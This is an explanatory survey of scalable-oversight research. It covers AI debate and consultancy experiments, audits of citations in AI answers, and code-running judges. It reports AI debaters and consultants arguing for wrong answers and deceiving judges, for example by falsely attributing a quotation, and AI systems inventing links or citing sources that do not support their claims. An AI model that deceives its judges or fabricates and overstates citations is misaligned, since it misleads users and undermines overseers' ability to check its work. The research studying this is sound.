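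A debate that allows only quotations resembles the pixel game. In both, the two sides choose genuine fragments of something the judge can't see, and the judge works out which answer the fragments fit. In the Tangier debate, the debater falsely claimed in its own prose that Paul was the speaker. If limited to quotations, it could still have chosen the narrator's lines, but it could not have told the judge that Paul said them.

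The result may not apply to people, who are persuaded by different things. In the same paper, two weak debaters with very different ratings from model judges produced nearly the same results with human judges. But earlier experiments with people also found that adding arguments to excerpts helped little.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, showed judges one written argument for each of two answers. Excerpts from the passage made the judges more accurate, but the arguments did not, possibly because nobody could reply to them. The researchers therefore hired professional writers to add a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). The judges, the 16 best from a trial, had access to the passage and up to five minutes per judgment.

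With excerpts alone, these judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly and 17.5% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. With excerpts, arguments and counter-arguments, they answered 72.2% correctly and 20.7% incorrectly. The difference is not statistically significant, and there is no evidence here that the arguments helped. When the researchers changed the payments to reward caution, the error rates were almost the same, at 13.7% without arguments and 13.3% with them.

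These judges could look at the passage, so they needed a debater less than the judges in the later experiments did. The two-turn study therefore shows that argument adds little for a reader who already has the relevant excerpts and some time with the text, but not how much it helps a reader who has no access to the text.

### Why judges still chose wrong answers

Khan and colleagues read all 161 cases in which a human judge chose the wrong answer, which made up 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. The table gives the main causes, and a single mistake could have several.

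| Cause of the mistake | Share of wrongly judged debates | Share of wrongly judged consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The side with the right answer chose poor quotations | 67% | 13% |
| The judge could not get key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer | Does not apply | 74% |
| The right answer was hard to show by quotation | 26% | 5% |
| The debater with the right answer did not respond adequately to its opponent | 26% | Does not apply |
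| The judge misread the exchange or overlooked evidence | 25% | 11% |
| The right answer was only implicit in the story | 14% | 4% |

In most of the wrongly judged debates, the debater with the right answer did not use the matching software well, and none of the recorded causes is a fault in the software itself. Often the story contained a line that proved the debater's case or disproved the opponent's, but the debater quoted something else or repeated an earlier quotation. More capable debaters should make fewer of these mistakes.

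Quotation checks help less when quotations are a poor way to show the answer. One question in the two-turn study asks about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The right answer is that the ship wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is that it is delivering them to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship says its masters will be displeased if the captives arrive damaged. The writer with the right answer added that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no excerpt can prove that. A different trusted check could help, because software can confirm that the words "bounty hunter" never appear in the story. Even then, the story might describe bounty hunters in other words.

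The largest problem in consultancies is omission, as in the Haron Gorka case. An ordinary answer with quotations has the same weakness, because no opponent is looking for passages the system left out.

Michael and colleagues found similar causes with human debaters, most of them members of a university debating team. In 46% of the wrongly judged debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. The experimenters suggest requiring at least one more round after the opening statements, and another whenever the judge has just changed sides. These percentages are rough because they come from only about 25 wrongly judged debates.

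### Access to the text or better reasoning

A judge who can't see the story may do better after a debate because the debate reveals pieces of the story, and perhaps also because it helps the judge reason about them. Help with reasoning matters more if future AI systems surpass their judges in reasoning as well as in what they have read.

The experiment by Michael and colleagues shows that judges' accuracy does not depend only on how much text they see. Judges were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with people, even though consultants showed them more of the story, an average of 5.8% compared with 3.5% in debates. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time despite supplying genuine text. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim in a debate becomes more credible when the opponent fails to refute it, even if nobody quotes anything in support. The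 single pixel in the cat-and-dog game works the same way.

The benefit depended on the debaters' skill. When GPT-4 argued in place of people, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, not a significant difference. GPT-4 supplied about 127 characters of new quotation per round of debate, compared with 362 for the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations. It was also poor at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, perhaps because they could recognize its clumsy lies more easily than its honest arguments.

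Accuracy also does not reflect how much time the judge spends. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops immediately scores −1. The average was −0.89 in debates between people but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions. In those three, judges would have scored better on average by stopping immediately at 50%, because the formula deducts points for extra rounds and heavily penalises confident mistakes.

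Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared tasks with and without a hidden text. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models of varying strength acted as judges on nine sets of questions. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read, and they could use a quotation checker. The other six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

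Debate beat consultancy on both kinds of task. However, Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. It is a harder test to compare debate with a judge working alone:

- With a hidden article, debate made every judge except the weakest more accurate than answering unaided. But all four judges did better still when they simply read the article.
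- Among the five text-only sets without a hidden article, GPT-3.5 gained from debate. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. The weakest judge did worse with debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

Khan and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their preliminary tests. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself with no hidden text, it did worse than a single model on nine of ten benchmarks. Claude 2 did not benefit from judging debates between copies of GPT-4 either.

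Most of the measured gain in the hidden-text experiments therefore seems to come from getting the right pieces of text to the judge. This is still useful when the source is too long for the judge to read. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges of human debates saw only about 1,000 characters of an average story and came within 8.5 points of the best accuracy the researchers thought possible. But the experiments provide little evidence about whether a judge can follow an argument too difficult for the judge to produce.

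Kenton and colleagues also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend, which is closer to normal use. On questions with a hidden article, it chose the right answer 88% of the time. Judges were more accurate with consultancy than with debate, because they tended to accept whatever the consultant said and the consultant was usually right. When the model chose the wrong answer, judges noticed the error far more often in debate than in consultancy. Debate is therefore most useful when undetected errors are harmful enough to justify mistakenly rejecting some correct answers.

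### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Almost all the judges in the hidden-story experiments started with no opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which people with strong views about COVID-19 judged factual claims on the subject. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views and half were sceptical of them. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants, which had to cite the relevant reference sources they were given.

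Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. In the 140 consultancies where the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge ended with the right answer only 49.3% of the time. Among judges with mainstream views, 23% of consultancies turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 9% of debates. The difference came from having an opponent, not from access to citations, since the consultants had reference sources too.

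Judges with sceptical views gained about as much from debate as other judges did. They also gained from consultancy, and the difference between the two protocols was not significant for this group. The study doesn't isolate the effect of argument, because debaters could introduce evidence from their sources that the judges did not have.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, studies debate without a source text. Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), relying on what it had learned in training. The judges were weaker models or people without expertise, and about half of them held a false belief about the general topic beforehand.

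Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. When several people judged the same debate and their weighted votes were combined, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Debate can therefore help people even without a trusted check, but the result is modest. Individual judges still chose the wrong answer about 42% of the time, compared with 12% in the debates with verified quotations. That comparison does not measure the value of the quotation tool, because the questions, debaters and judges' prior beliefs also differed.

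Model judges had mixed results. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. The paper also cites a 2026 finding by Elasky and colleagues that, without a hidden source, debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at classifying the answers. The doubt that Kenton and colleagues raised about debates in which the judge already has all the information still applies to newer models.

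All these experiments with language use free-form debate, in which the debaters argue as they like and the judge weighs the whole transcript. Halving and cross-examination instead reduce the dispute to one step. Radhakrishnan's project chose the free-form format to make debates less brittle, and accepted that some questions would take a great deal of resources to resolve or be impossible to resolve. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies the format itself. In free-form debate, a verified quotation is one piece of evidence among many, and the judge has to decide how much it matters.

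## Requiring quotations and auditing citations in generated answers

Most people who look something up with an AI system get a single answer with citations, and no opposing debater checks it. A reader can audit such an answer claim by claim, in five steps:

1. The claim has a citation.
2. The cited source exists and opens.
3. The quotation matches the source.
4. The quotation supports the whole claim.
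5. The answer leaves out nothing material.

The steps that take the least work come first, and a claim that fails one of them doesn't need the more laborious ones. If the answer gives only a link, the third step doesn't apply, but the reader then has to search the source for the supporting passage.

In an example from *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of clinical answers, Claude Opus 5 advised counselling a patient to take 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting at 12 weeks' gestation, to reduce her risk of preeclampsia (a dangerous complication of pregnancy). It quoted a guideline's recommendation to counsel patients about 81 mg of aspirin a day for this purpose. The guideline exists and contains the quoted words, but they don't mention 12 weeks, so the claim fails at the fourth step. Even if the quotation included the timing, the reader would need to know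 whether the guideline advises some patients against aspirin.

| Step | What software can settle | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has a citation | Whether a citation follows the sentence | Whether the sentence makes a claim that needs one |
| The source exists and opens | Whether the link or identifier leads to a page | What to conclude when a page blocks automated visitors |
| The quotation matches | Whether the words appear in the source | How much difference in punctuation or wording to allow |
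| The quotation supports the whole claim | Nothing | Everything |
| Nothing material is missing | Whether a given phrase appears elsewhere in the sources | Whether the missing material would change the conclusion |

### GopherCite and Quote-Tuning

GopherCite, an early system, made it impossible for the third step to fail. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), researchers at DeepMind trained a 280-billion-parameter model to write an answer, the title of a document retrieved through Google Search and a quotation from that document. Special symbols marked where each part began and ended. Once the model had opened a quotation, the software let it produce only words that continued a passage in the document. Without this constraint, an early version copied its quotations exactly about 75% of the time.

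Menick and colleagues also trained GopherCite on human ratings to make the quotations useful as evidence. Raters judged whether each answer was a reasonable reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. If they needed any other information, the answer counted as unsupported. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict these ratings and which of two answers people would prefer. GopherCite then wrote many answers to each question and showed the one with the highest predicted score.

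GopherCite used the same score to decide when to abstain, declining to answer if even its best answer scored too low. Raters found its answers both reasonable and supported on 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. When the system declined the third of questions where its best answers scored lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80% of the answers it gave.

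These ratings measured whether the evidence supported an answer, not whether the answer was true. GopherCite treated every page that the search engine returned as reliable, and it could find misleading evidence even in authoritative sources. Menick and colleagues showed this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions meant to elicit common misconceptions. They suggested debate as one way to discourage misleading quotations.

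Quote-Tuning, a later method, did without a search engine. Language models memorise a good deal of their training text, and Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, rewarded a model for repeating what it had memorised from Wikipedia. The model wrote several answers to each question, and software gave each answer a score:

score = 25-character strings in the answer that also appear in Wikipedia ÷ all 25-character strings in the answer

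The software then paired a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length, and the model was trained to prefer the first. Matching their lengths kept the model from learning simply to write more. On one set of factual questions, the average score of a small Llama 2 model rose from 34.9% to 54.5%.

One of those questions asked who had won the most MVP awards in American professional basketball. Before training, the model answered LeBron James and scored 3.9%. After training, it correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, who won six, and scored 60.6%.

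But 25 characters is only four or five words. If a model swapped the names in a long sentence from Wikipedia, most of the strings would still match even though the sentence would be false. Readers also can't tell from the score which article to open. Measuring overlap with trusted text is a weaker test than matching one whole quotation to one named source.

### Exact quotations that support half a claim

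Strong models no longer need special training to quote accurately. Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked fourteen models 222 clinical questions about four American guidelines on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of cardiovascular disease. A language model had written the questions from 74 subsections of the guidelines, so each question had an answer in the text. Another model selected the relevant sections for each question, and all fourteen worked from the same selection. They were told to answer in two or three short sentences and to attach a short, exact quotation to every claim.

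The audit had four stages:

1. Software removed the citations and split the answer into sentences. A model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, decided which sentences made a clinical claim.
2. Software checked whether a citation followed each claim. A citation counted only for the nearest claim before it.
3. Software searched the cited section for the quotation. It ignored differences in capitalization, spacing and dashes. It also accepted an ellipsis if the pieces appeared in the right order, which the quotation tools used in debates would reject.
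4. DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the question, the claim and its matching quotations, and decided whether they supported every point of the claim, some points or none, or contradicted it.

The researchers then tried to repair claims whose quotations supported only some of their points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash looked for a passage containing the missing points in the sections that the answering model had received, and software confirmed that the passage was there. The table shows the results for seven of the models, as percentages of each model's claims.

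| Model | Has a matching quotation | Fully supported by its quotations | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

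The weakest models failed at the mechanical steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied only 69% of its quotations accurately enough to pass. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, where they counted only for the last claim.

Claude Opus 5 passed the mechanical steps almost perfectly, with a matching quotation for 645 of its 658 claims. Only two of those claims had quotations that supported no part of them. But 399 claims had quotations that supported only some of their points, usually because the claim added a detail, like the 12 weeks in the aspirin example. In 40 cases the claim was stronger than the quotation, for instance because it changed "should" to "must".

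The search found the missing passage for 316 claims, nearly half of all the claims Claude Opus 5 made. In these cases, the model had the evidence but did not quote enough of it. The remaining 98 claims are more worrying. Thirteen had no matching quotation, 29 had a missing detail that the search could not find, and 56 had other problems that the search did not cover. A reader who sees only the answer can't tell these 98 claims from the 316 that a longer quotation would have fixed.

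Part of the gap comes from Claude Opus 5 writing longer sentences than GPT-5.4, since a long sentence has more points to support. But even among claims under 25 words that had quotations, Claude Opus 5 fully supported only 59%, compared with 81% for GPT-5.4. Asking for a quotation that "supports EVERY point the claim makes" instead of a short one raised Claude Opus 5 from 37.1% to 54.0% and GPT-5.4 from 75.6% to 88.2%. In two repeats with the original instructions, Claude Opus 5 reached about 43%, so the published 37.1% is at the low end.

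All these support figures depend on a model's judgment. Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims without seeing the model's verdicts, and they agreed with it on 91% and 89%. Whenever they disagreed with the model, it was stricter. A different model judge, Grok 4.3, was stricter still and found full support for only 30% of the claims that Claude Opus 5 had backed with quotations, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The percentages depend on the judge, but every judge found that quotations were exact much more often than they supported the claim.

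The figures after the search are less certain. Software confirmed that each new passage was genuine, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash both chose the passages and was the only judge of whether they supplied the missing points. It found a passage for at least 87% of the claims it searched for, whichever model had written them. Either the evidence was nearly always there or DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted passages too easily.

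### Links to pages that never existed

The clinical study was a favourable setting because the sources were few, reliable and known to contain the answers. The setting is harder for a *deep research agent*, which searches the web many times and writes a long report with citations, so the audit must first check whether the sources exist.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links in answers from ten Google, OpenAI and Anthropic systems to 100 research questions, and from three newer models to 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. Software requested each page and, if it didn't load, looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. A dead link counted as stale if the archive had a copy, meaning that the page had once existed, and as invented if it didn't.

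Among the ten systems, 5–18% of links were dead and 3–13% were invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode had the highest rate of invented links, at 13.3%. It gave about 113 links per question, so a typical report contained around 15 invented ones. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 3.5% of links were invented, and most of the dead links were stale rather than invented. For four of OpenAI's search models, every dead link was invented.

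The two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models that ran a simpler search. Most of this difference comes from the Gemini agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links. Citing more pages did not make each citation more reliable. Among the three newer models, GPT-5.1 gave over four times as many links per question as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its links were dead twice as often.

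Rao and colleagues call their rates of invention lower bounds, partly because they did not count a page as dead if it blocked their software. But a real page would count as invented if it disappeared before the archive saved it, so the rates could be too high for obscure subjects.

Checking citations for dead links is easy to automate. Rao and colleagues gave three models an 83-line link checker and let them correct their answers before finishing. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker could not classify another 10–20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and blocks. When the researchers opened 600 of these links in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked.

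A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had already flagged. Developers could avoid this problem by allowing a system to cite only pages it has opened, much as GopherCite could quote only words from a retrieved document.

### Working links and unsupported claims

A checker of this kind can't determine whether a page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models research 130 questions and write reports. A rule-based parser paired each claim with its links without using a language model. The software then opened every link, and a model judged whether the page matched the claim's topic and supported its facts.

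For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94–100% of links worked and 81–96% led to a page on the right topic, but only 39–77% of citations supported the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of support, at 76.8%. The share of GPT-5.4's links that worked rounded to 100.0%, but only 47.7% of its citations supported the claim. Someone who only checked whether GPT-5.4's links opened would have found almost nothing wrong.

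In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) found the same pattern in biomedical research. Three open-weight models used ten biomedical search tools to answer questions that science has not settled, so they had to find and cite evidence themselves rather than copy a known answer. One answer stated that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective. The figure was roughly right and the model named the correct trial, but the paper identifier it gave belonged to an eye study that does not mention vaccines.

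Of 4,863 identifiers, the models had invented only about 35, or 0.7%. An earlier count was more than ten times as high because it treated temporary refusals by a busy database as missing records. A model judge then read the title and abstract of each real source and found that 15.9% of 4,649 citations did not support the claim, 46.7% partially supported it and 37.4% fully supported it. A second model judge put the share with no support at 10.6%. People without medical training flagged fewer citations than the model judges did and often disagreed with them, so the true rate is uncertain until experts check it.

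Jeong also had a language model write reference answers for the questions. Nearly all the papers it cited were real, but about 74% of a sample of them did not support the claims they were cited for. Using these answers to grade other models would have rewarded false citations.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues) used 303 questions to audit public search engines and research agents as they worked in August 2025. The method uses two grids, each with a row for every statement in the answer and a column for every source. The first grid marks the sources that each statement cites, and the second marks the sources that a model judges to support it. *Citation accuracy* is the share of citations in the first grid that are also marked in the second. In the paper's illustration, four of an answer's seven citations point to a source that supports the statement, so its citation accuracy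 is 4/7, or 57%.

The second grid also reveals statements that no listed source supports. In reports from GPT-5's deep research mode, 12.5% of relevant statements had no support in any source, while about 21% of citations pointed to a source that did not support the statement. Some of those miscited statements probably had support elsewhere in the list, so the evidence was available but the answer did not point to it, as with many of Claude Opus 5's clinical claims. Perplexity's deep research mode did far worse, with 97.5% of relevant statements unsupported. The model judge's verdicts correlated with human labels at only 0.62, so small differences between systems mean little.

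| Study | Systems | Sources that exist or open | Citations that support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | Eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 94–100% | 39–77% |
| Jeong | Three open-weight models | 99.3% | 37% fully, 84% at least partly |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Public search engines and research agents | About 85% | 31–79% |

Whether partial support counts affects these results as much as the choice of model does. The results for Jeong's models go from poor to good when partial support is counted. In the clinical study, 97.7% of Claude Opus 5's claims had at least partial support, but only 37.1% had full support. An audit that reports one figure for "supported" claims needs to state whether that figure includes partial support.

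### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues tested whether agents find better evidence when they can search for longer. They limited GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to between 2 and 150 tool calls, such as running a search or opening a page. The table shows the share of citations that supported the claim.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
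| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 points for Claude Opus 4.6. Over the same range, at least 92% of links worked and led to a page on the right topic, so monitoring only the links would have missed the drop in support.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, where a model that has read many pages is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page. The experiment doesn't rule out other causes. The parser treats a citation as covering all the uncited sentences just before it. If longer searches lead to longer passages between citations, the score would fall even if the model attributed each fact correctly. The paper gives no margins of error, and a report based on two tool calls probably has few citations, so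 the high starting points are uncertain. The steady decline for both models is still good evidence that more searching does not fix weak citations.

### Evidence that the answer leaves out

An answer can pass the first four steps and still mislead by omission. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measured one form of this with 168 questions on controversial subjects. Many of the questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", lean towards one side. They counted an answer as one-sided unless it included at least one statement for each side.

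GPT-5's deep research mode had the lowest share of unsupported statements of any system in the audit, but 54.7% of its answers to these questions were one-sided. The figure for Microsoft Copilot's Think Deeper mode was 94.8%. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about the same controversy from opposite directions, each answer favoured the side its question assumed. Both answers could cite real sources accurately, because published material supports each side.

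This is a crude test of omission. An answer can pass with a single sentence for the other side, however weak, and the test applies only to questions with two recognised sides. It would not catch, for example, a medical answer that left out a serious side effect.

An auditor has to look beyond the cited sources to find omissions of that kind. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, point out that a cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Reports also contain claims without citations, often because the agent combined several documents. Their checker, DeepFact-Eval, therefore ignores the report's sources. It reads the whole report to interpret the claim, searches the web for relevant documents and queries each one in detail. It repeats this until it has enough evidence or reaches a limit, then labels the claim supported, inconclusive or contradicted.

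To measure such a checker, the researchers needed claims with reliable labels, which were hard to get. They asked specialists with PhD-level training to check reports in their own fields. A quarter of the claims were secret tests with known answers. Most of these were real sentences that the researchers had altered to contain an error, such as a misattributed citation or a missing qualification. Working alone, the specialists labelled only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four fifths of the test claims were faulty, so the specialists must have mislabelled at least 24% of those.

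The specialists did much better when they reviewed a disagreement. In each new round, a model checked the claims and had to submit its evidence wherever it disagreed with the current label. The specialist then compared the two explanations and kept the better one. After three rounds with increasingly capable models, accuracy on the test claims reached 90.9%. By then the specialists had more evidence and had seen some claims several times, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the evidence and how much from the repeated reviews.

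DeepFact-Eval judged 83.4% of claims correctly on the final set of labels, 14.3 percentage points more than the best earlier research agent used as a checker and 24.9 points more than the best conventional fact-checker. It still misjudged about one claim in six, and a report can contain hundreds of claims.

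## Running code to test an answer

Anyone can find out what a program does by running it, whereas deciding whether a quotation supports a claim takes judgment. For example, a prover might supply a function that counts the numbers from *a* to *b* that are divisible by *k* and have as many even digits as odd ones. The judge runs the function with *a* = 10, *b* = 20 and *k* = 3, and it returns 2.

The run shows that this program gave this output on this input in this environment. To know that 2 is right, the judge has to get the correct answer another way, here by working out that only 12 and 18 qualify. The function could still be wrong for every other input. The environment matters because a program that finishes in time on one machine may be too slow on another. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore compiled all the programs in their benchmark with the same settings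 and ran the correct ones several times in case the verdict changed.

A judge can use runs in three ways:

| Use | What a failure shows | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Running supplied tests | The program and the test disagree, so one of them is wrong | The program gives the expected outputs for those inputs |
| Searching for a failing input | The program is wrong | Nobody has found a failing input yet |
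| Recomputing a claimed result | The result is wrong | The result is right, or is wrong with only a small, known probability |

In a debate about code, a failing input settles a dispute because both sides can run the code on it. It serves the same purpose as the single pixel in the cat-and-dog game.

### Recomputing a claimed result

Repeating a whole computation takes as much work as doing it the first time, but some results are much easier to check than to produce. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of putting *n* items in an order that respects a list of rules such as "A comes before B". There can be up to *n*! correct orders, too many to store, but a short program can check that a proposed order follows every rule.

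Matrix multiplication has a check of this kind that uses random numbers. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published it in the 1970s. Suppose the prover claims that *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, where each matrix has *n* rows and *n* columns. The judge does the following:

1. After the prover has stated *C*, pick a random column *r* of *n* zeros and ones.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result.
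3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. Reject *C* if the two results differ.

A correct product always passes, because *A*(*Br*) equals (*AB*)*r*. To see how the check catches a wrong one, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover claims that the last number is 51. There are four possible choices of *r*:

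| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fails |

A wrong product fails the test for at least half of the possible 0/1 vectors *r*, however large the matrices. Let *D* = *AB* − *C*, so that the test detects an error whenever *Dr* is nonzero. If *C* is wrong, *D* has a nonzero entry *d* in some row *i* and column *j*. With the other entries of *r* held fixed, changing the *j*th from 0 to 1 changes the *i*th entry of *Dr* by *d*, so at most one of the two values can make that entry of *Dr* zero. A wrong product therefore passes one trial with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent trials with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

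For *n* = 1,000, one trial multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes about 3 million multiplications of numbers. Twenty trials take about 60 million, while computing the product by the ordinary method takes a billion.

The bound holds against any prover that doesn't know *r* in advance, but one that does could choose errors that cancel out. The arithmetic must also be exact, because rounding can make the two results differ slightly even when the product is correct. If the judge allows for rounding, errors smaller than the allowance can pass.

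No similar bound exists for testing programs in general. Freivalds' check works because a wrong product fails for at least half the choices of *r*, but a bug in a program may affect very few inputs. If it affects one input in a million, 100,000 random tests have less than a 10% chance of finding it.

### Searching for a failing input

Deng and colleagues trained a model called Arbiter to look for such bugs. Arbiter receives a contest problem and a program that may or may not solve it. It can write and run its own tests, but it can't see the official tests or a correct solution. It then submits a verdict and an explanation. If it flags a possible fault that an input could expose, it also submits a short script that prints a failing input.

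Separate software replays the evidence. It first checks that the input obeys the problem's rules, because a program doesn't have to handle illegal inputs. It then compares the program's behaviour on that input with a reference solution's, allowing for problems with several correct answers. Without a trusted reference, a disagreement between two programs wouldn't show which, if either, is wrong.

One program that Arbiter examined had full marks on the official tests. It had to construct a list of numbers that met certain conditions, such as having a given minimum. The program used 0 internally to mean "no minimum", but 0 was also a legal minimum. Arbiter found the conflict and wrote a 14-byte input specifying a list of one number with a minimum of 0. The program reported that no such list exists, although a list containing only 0 is correct. A person can check this counterexample by hand without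 understanding the rest of the program.

Another program with full marks gave no wrong answers on 2,000 random tests. Arbiter then found a loop in the code that would run 40 billion times if 200,000 items all belonged to one group. It built that input, and the program exceeded its time limit. Random tests were unlikely to produce such an input, so Arbiter had to read the code to know what to test.

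Deng and colleagues used two benchmarks. The first contains 1,525 faulty programs from a contest site, of which 1,046 had passed the site's standard tests before another user found a failing input. Because a judge could get every verdict right on this benchmark by rejecting everything, Deng and colleagues built a second one, USACO-Judge, to test whether judges recognise correct programs too. Five language models and five people wrote its 900 programs, which cover 39 problems. A third of the programs are correct.

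In the table, the first column of results covers both benchmarks and the other two cover USACO-Judge. Arbiter is a trained version of Qwen3.6-35B.

| Judge | Wrong programs for which it found a failing input | Correct programs it accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, reading only | 16% | 33% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, running code | 41% | 68% | 71% |
| Arbiter, running code | 63% | 73% | 87% |
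| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reading only | 31% | 61% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running code | 58% | 90% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5, reading only | 82% | 85% | 92% |

Running code helped both untrained models find failing inputs and recognise correct programs. Some of the gain may come from working longer, since Qwen3.6-35B wrote four to six times as much text per program when it could run code. A stronger model can also make up for not running code. GPT-5.5 found the most failing inputs by reading alone, but its output cost about 29 cents per program, compared with less than half a cent for Arbiter.

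Qwen3.6-35B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash rejected fewer of the contest site's faulty programs when they could run code than when they could only read the programs. Qwen3.6-35B's rejection rate fell from 87% to 69%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fell from 73% to 64%. The models may have accepted faulty programs because their own tests missed the bugs. Qwen3.6-35B's 87% is less impressive than it looks, because without code execution it also rejected two thirds of the correct programs in USACO-Judge.

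The replay is necessary because judges report failures that don't occur. On the 1,046 harder programs from the contest site, about 30% of the legal inputs that Arbiter proposed did not break the program. A successful replay also doesn't prove that the judge's explanation is right. Three competitive programmers assessed 400 of Arbiter's explanations. Among those that came with a proposed failing input, the input broke the program for 72% of the correct explanations and 10% of the others.

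When Arbiter accepts a program, its verdict is still a judgment, with no evidence that anyone can replay. On the harder problems in USACO-Judge, 17% of the programs it accepted were wrong. Its verdicts can still help researchers choose among candidates. When Arbiter reviewed 64 programs for each problem in a coding benchmark and the researchers picked one it accepted, the pick was correct 82.6% of the time, compared with 66.2% for a random pick and 86.3% for perfect selection.

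Tools do not always help model judges this much. On three benchmarks, You et al. compared five judges that gather their own evidence and found uneven gains. Those benchmarks mostly test whether a judge agrees with people's preferences, and running code helps less with that than with finding bugs.

### How test coverage changes verdicts

Most judges rely on tests that someone else has written. Tests that are too simple can let wrong programs pass, and illegal inputs or wrong expected outputs can make correct programs fail.

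Wang and colleagues found many tests of the second kind in CodeContests, a large collection of contest problems used to train and evaluate models. Earlier researchers had created most of its tests by altering existing ones. Of 1.18 million such tests, only 67.1% had inputs that obeyed the problem's rules.

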